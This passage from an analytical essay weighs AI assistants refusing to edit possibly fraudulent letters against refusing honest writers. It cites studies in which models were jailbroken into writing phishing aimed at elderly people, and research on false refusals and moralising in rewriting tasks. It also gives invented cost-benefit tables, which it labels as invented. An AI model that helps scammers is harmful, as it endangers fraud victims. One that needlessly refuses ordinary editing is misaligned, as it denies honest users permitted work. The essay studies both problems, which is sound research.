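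The narrow rule may also be better as it stands. In the earlier example of a million requests, it would refuse 200 scammers and about 500 honest writers, compared with 300 and 19,990 for the broad rule. The broad rule would therefore refuse 100 more scammers, but with about 195 more false refusals for each. If most of those 100 scammers get their edit from another tool, that is probably too many false refusals.

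Sensitivity is an imperfect measure because its formula assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Researchers have questioned this assumption for human judgements of phishing, and *Signal Detection Theory (SDT) Is Effective for Modeling User Behavior* (2018) examined it. The assumption may also be wrong for an assistant's refusals.

Very low rates are also hard to measure. If an assistant refuses none of 1,000 different honest requests, its actual false refusal rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, an assistant that stops 40% of the fraud has a *d′* of 2.5, not 3.0. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.05%, testers would need to send about 6,000 different honest requests and get no refusals. Sending the same 100 drafts sixty times would not be enough.

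### A trial with readers

The assistant test can't show whether an edit puts Mr Harris in more danger. To find out, researchers would have to show people fraudulent and honest messages, each with and without mistakes. Readers could play a bookkeeper who has each supplier's usual email address and telephone number on file. A fraudulent message might come from an address that differs by one letter from the one on file. Without a clue like this, nobody could tell a fraudulent message from an honest one.

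Half of the readers should be native speakers of English. Each reader should see a random mix of the four kinds of message, but never two versions of the same message. The assistant could produce the corrected versions, so that the trial includes any change of tone it makes. If the researchers add a version that a person has corrected with as few changes as possible, they can separate the effects of grammar and tone.

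For each message, the reader chooses whether to pay, call the number on file, reply, delete the message or report it, and then rates how suspicious it seems. The trial needs both answers because Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, found that people perform differently when they judge an email and when they decide what to do with it. The trial should also count calls and deletions separately, because a call settles whether a notice is genuine, while deleting a genuine notice may leave the supplier unpaid. Readers can manage a fair number of messages. A short test described in *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* has 40 emails and takes about ten minutes.

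The honest messages are essential. Here are some invented results, in which "suspected" means that the reader did anything other than pay or reply:

| Version | Fraudulent messages suspected | Honest messages suspected | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mistakes | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| Without mistakes | 40% | 10% | 1.0 |

The mistakes made these readers warier of all messages. Suspicion of fraudulent messages rose from 40% to 60%, but suspicion of honest messages doubled, and *d′* hardly changed. If the researchers had shown only fraudulent messages, they would have concluded that mistakes help readers spot fraud. If readers had suspected only 10% of the honest messages with mistakes, *d′* would have been 1.5, and the mistakes would have improved their judgement, perhaps by prompting them to look at the sender's address.

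Phishing researchers have confused wariness with judgement before. *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability* (Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues, 2007) reports a study of 40 people in which the share of phishing pages in a test varied from 25% to 100%. The number of pages people labelled as phishing did not correlate with the actual number. After training, they labelled many more pages as phishing, again regardless of how many there were.

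General wariness can still protect people if mistakes are more common in fraudulent messages, as in the earlier invented inbox (40% against 10%). With the reactions in the table, readers of that inbox would suspect

fraudulent: 40% × 60% + 60% × 40% = 48%

honest: 10% × 20% + 90% × 10% = 11%

If an assistant corrected every message, these figures would fall to 40% and 10%. Out of 1,000 emails, 10 of them fraudulent, recipients would miss about one more fraudulent email and suspect about ten fewer honest senders. The trial would measure both the harm of polishing to recipients and its benefit to honest writers.

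The loss of wariness might matter more than one would expect from these small numbers. In *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, Canfield and Fischhoff (2018) simulated the costs and benefits of anti-phishing measures and found that making people more cautious had a greater net benefit than making them better at telling phishing from honest mail.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also included honest messages, which gave its ratings a baseline. On average, participants found older phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than honest mail, but they found the AI-written ones less suspicious than honest mail.

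Non-native readers need their own comparison of messages with and without mistakes, because groups differ before anyone changes the grammar. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) repeated an American phishing experiment with 300 Germans and 300 Japanese, after native speakers had translated everything except the web addresses. The Germans were less susceptible than the other two groups even without any help. The trial should therefore measure how much each group's reactions change when the mistakes are removed. The instructions could be in the reader's own language, but the messages would have to stay in English.

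If mistakes raise the share of readers who suspect a fraudulent message from 42% to 50%, researchers need about 600 judgements each of the versions with and without mistakes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Several judgements from one reader provide less information than the same number from different readers. Testing whether the effect of mistakes differs by eight points between native and non-native readers would take about four times as many judgements in all.

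Researchers could send the test messages to real inboxes, as *Linguistic Hooks* did with phishing emails in four kinds of wording. The African immigrant students clicked on 36 of 568 emails (6.3%) and the American-born students on 68 of 736 (9.2%). None of the emails contained mistakes, so the experiment did not measure the effect of removing them. An ethics board allowed the researchers to send the emails without asking the students first, and nine students withdrew their data when they learned what had happened. A false notice about a supplier's bank account would be harder to justify because it might lead a bookkeeper to stop a real payment, so role-playing is safer, though less realistic.

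### From the assistant to the reader

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, came closest to combining the two experiments. They sent each of six AI models 40 requests, in four groups of ten, for scam messages aimed at older people. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 complied least often. Each of the other four models complied with 70% or more of the requests in at least one group.

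The researchers then sent one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve of them, or 11%, clicked on a link. The researchers call these people "compromised", but the link led straight to a page that explained the study, and nobody lost money. With so few volunteers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 18%. The volunteers also knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them more careful than usual.

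Eight of the twelve clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's model, and none came from the 73 written by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's. The emails used different templates, so these counts don't show that Meta's model is the most persuasive writer. One of Meta's emails offered a free coffee, which may tempt people more than other offers, whichever model writes the email.

The study can't show how much polishing helps a scam. The models wrote whole messages on request, so they supplied the content as well as the grammar. The volunteers received no version with mistakes and none by a human scammer, so there is no baseline for the 11%. The researchers also didn't report reactions to honest emails, which would have shown how wary the volunteers were in general. The six models are now more than a year old, so their refusal rates are out of date.

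The study's two-part design is still worth copying. An editing trial could give each assistant the same faulty drafts and show readers both the originals and the edited versions. If an assistant refused to edit a draft, its readers would see the original. The trial would then measure how the whole policy affects readers, including its refusals, but it would have to assume that scammers who were refused didn't get help elsewhere.

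### Existing tests of refusals and fraud

Developers already test for false refusals. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest false refusal rates of any recent model. Two months later, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Reporting both measures together is good practice, but these results cover sensitive topics in general.

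The older public tests have become too easy. Jordan ran six models on 7,664 prompts from ten collections and found that the models hardly ever refused on the classic tests of false refusal. An assistant could pass all of these tests and still refuse to edit suppliers' letters. Jordan also took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or a text to send, and rewrote them as requests to explain the same topic. The models always complied with 263 of the rewritten requests. An edited letter is a text to send, so tests made up mostly of questions may underestimate how often assistants refuse to edit.

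*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives another reason to test editing separately. The researchers examined the internal activity of one of Meta's small models on tasks such as translation and rephrasing. Correct refusals of harmful requests followed a similar pattern across tasks, but false refusals followed a different pattern for each task. A developer that fixes false refusals in translation may therefore not have fixed them in other tasks. The researchers left rephrasing out of their list of harmless tasks because a request to make a call for violence more persuasive is itself harmful.

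A few researchers have measured how often models refuse to rewrite text, though not in connection with fraud. Im and colleagues asked nine models to remove the hatred from hateful messages while keeping their meaning. Depending on the model and the set of messages, between about 3% and 32% of the replies were refusals or contained unnecessary moralising, which the researchers counted as a kind of refusal. Mixtral's rate was 3.7% on one set and 32.5% on another, so the choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of model. The share of messages that attacked people for their nationality was 1.63 times as high among the false refusals as among all the messages.

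In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), models sometimes refused to improve social media posts, some of which contained hate speech. The paper measured these refusals only to exclude them from a study of something else.

Tests of fraud assistance have the opposite gap. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough one, built at the UK's AI Security Institute with help from law enforcement. The researchers asked fourteen models for help with romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft, and collected 20,088 replies. Of these, 88.5% were refusals or gave only generic information, while 5.6% gave material that a criminal could use immediately, or something more advanced.

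The institute graded each reply on two six-point scales, one for how ready it was to use and the other for how much information it added beyond a web search. A polished scam letter would earn at least a four on the first scale because it is ready to send, but it would score low on the second because it contains no information the scammer didn't supply. The conclusion that models gave scammers little useful information could therefore be correct even if the models corrected every scam letter they received. The test also included no honest users, so it can't measure how many the same safeguards would turn away.

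No published test seems to give assistants matched honest and fraudulent drafts to polish, then report how often they help with fraud, how often they refuse honest writers and how good their edits are. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-R1*, collected 8,564 cases of fraud and tested whether models fall for scams. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reviews tests of this kind and criticises most of them for reporting how much fraud a model catches but not how many honest messages it blocks. Its own test measures both, but for a model that filters incoming email.

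### A rule for comparing policies

Even complete test results would not show which policy is best, because stopping a scammer and refusing an honest writer have different values. A common unit, such as dollars, makes it possible to subtract one from the other:

net benefit = (scammers refused × share who give up × uplift × loss) − (honest writers refused × cost of a refusal)

The first bracket is the fraud prevented after substitution. For notices about new bank accounts, the inputs might be as follows:

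| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 fraudulent, 19,800 honest | Invented |
| Refused scammers who give up | 5% or 0.5% | Invented |
| Uplift from the edit | 8 extra payments per 100 messages | Invented; the trial with readers could estimate it |
| Loss per payment | $123,000 | FBI average for 2025 |
| Cost of refusing an honest writer | $5, $50 or $500 | Invented |
| Requests refused | Broad rule: 60% and 2%. Narrow rule: 40% and 0.05% | Invented; the assistant test could measure them |

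If 5% give up, refusing a scammer prevents about $490 in losses, as before. The broad rule refuses 120 scammers and 396 honest writers. If refusing an honest writer costs $50, its net benefit is

120 × $490 − 396 × $50 = $39,000

The narrow rule refuses 80 scammers and about 10 honest writers:

80 × $490 − 10 × $50 = $38,700

The two rules have almost equal net benefits at that cost. The next table gives their net benefits under the other assumptions, to the nearest hundred dollars.

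| Cost of refusing an honest writer | Broad, 5% give up | Narrow, 5% give up | Broad, 0.5% give up | Narrow, 0.5% give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $56,800 | $39,200 | $3,900 | $3,900 |
| $50 | $39,000 | $38,700 | −$13,900 | $3,400 |
| $500 | −$139,200 | $34,200 | −$192,100 | −$1,000 |

If 5% of scammers give up, the narrow rule is better whenever a false refusal costs more than about $51. If only 0.5% give up, that threshold falls to about $5. The narrow rule never does much net harm here, but the broad rule can do a lot if its designers have underestimated what refusal costs an honest supplier.

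A developer may also want to know whether a rule is better than editing everything. The rule breaks even when refusing an honest writer costs as much as the fraud it prevents for each honest writer it refuses. For the broad rule, that is the $148 calculated earlier. For the narrow rule, which refuses 80 scammers and 9.9 honest writers, it is

80 × $490 ÷ 9.9 ≈ $3,960

The narrow rule's figures are probably unrealistic for these notices. An honest notice and a fraudulent one can be identical, so no assistant could stop 40% of the impostors while refusing only one honest supplier in 2,000. Such accuracy is more realistic for requests whose content gives stronger evidence of fraud, such as password requests in a bank's name.

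The loss is the best-known input, but even it varies widely. Mai and colleagues cite an average loss of over £10,000 in British cases where a criminal impersonates a chief executive. Heiding and Lermen cite nearly $4.9 billion lost to online fraud by 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over in 2024, or about $33,000 each. If the loss is $13,000, roughly the British figure, the broad rule's break-even point falls from $148 to about $16.

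The most important unknown is the share of scammers who give up when they are refused editing help. Nobody has measured it, and changing it from 5% to 0.5% cuts the estimated benefit of refusing to a tenth. It is also unknown how much polishing helps a scam, what share of requests come from scammers, and how much harm it does to refuse an honest writer. Honest writers can also turn to other tools, so the estimate of that harm has to average over those who lose a minute and those who lose a customer.

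The same method works for gentler responses. Suppose an assistant edits every notice and offers a sentence inviting the customer to call. If reading the offer costs each of the 19,800 honest writers ten cents' worth of time, the total cost is $1,980. The offer pays for itself if it prevents one $123,000 loss per roughly 12,400 fraudulent notices, so it could be worth making even if nearly all impostors delete the sentence.

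A developer might still reject a rule that does more good than harm overall because it is unfair to non-native speakers. To avoid complicity, the assistant should also refuse to help a user who admits to fraud, regardless of the calculated benefit.

### What developers can measure in live use

Some of the missing numbers can only come from real conversations. A developer could count how often its assistant refuses each kind of editing request, by language and type of message, and have reviewers check a sample of the refusals. It could record how many refused users rephrase and try again. It could also offer the sentence about calling to a random half of users who submit payment notices, and count how many keep it.

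When investigators ban an account for fraud, the developer can look back at the account's earlier editing requests and see how many the assistant fulfilled. Like the emails in a phish bowl, these accounts are a biased sample, because they include only the fraud that someone noticed. A low rate of known fraud among edited letters could mean that there is little fraud or that investigators are missing most of it.

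A developer can't see what users do after they leave. An impostor who closes the conversation after a refusal may have given up or may be typing the same request into another chatbot. Companies could find out by comparing records of banned accounts, but they would have to share information about people who might be innocent. The developer also won't learn whether Mr Harris paid unless he reports the fraud and someone connects his report to the conversation.

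The company can make that connection only if it keeps private letters. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that people who want to use Fable 5 must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. A supplier may not notice a missing payment within that time, and a romance scam can last for months, so the relevant conversation may be gone when the victim complains. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but also create a large store of bank details, love letters and job applications, many of them about people who never agreed to the company's terms.

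Measuring the language gap in live use raises its own privacy problem, because the developer has to know which users are non-native writers, and few people state their first language when they ask for an edit. A program could guess it from their mistakes, but the developer would then be labelling people by probable origin to check that it treats them equally. The developer could instead ask volunteers for their first language and publish only totals for large groups. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the developer can also measure the gap with the matched requests, which need no information about real users.
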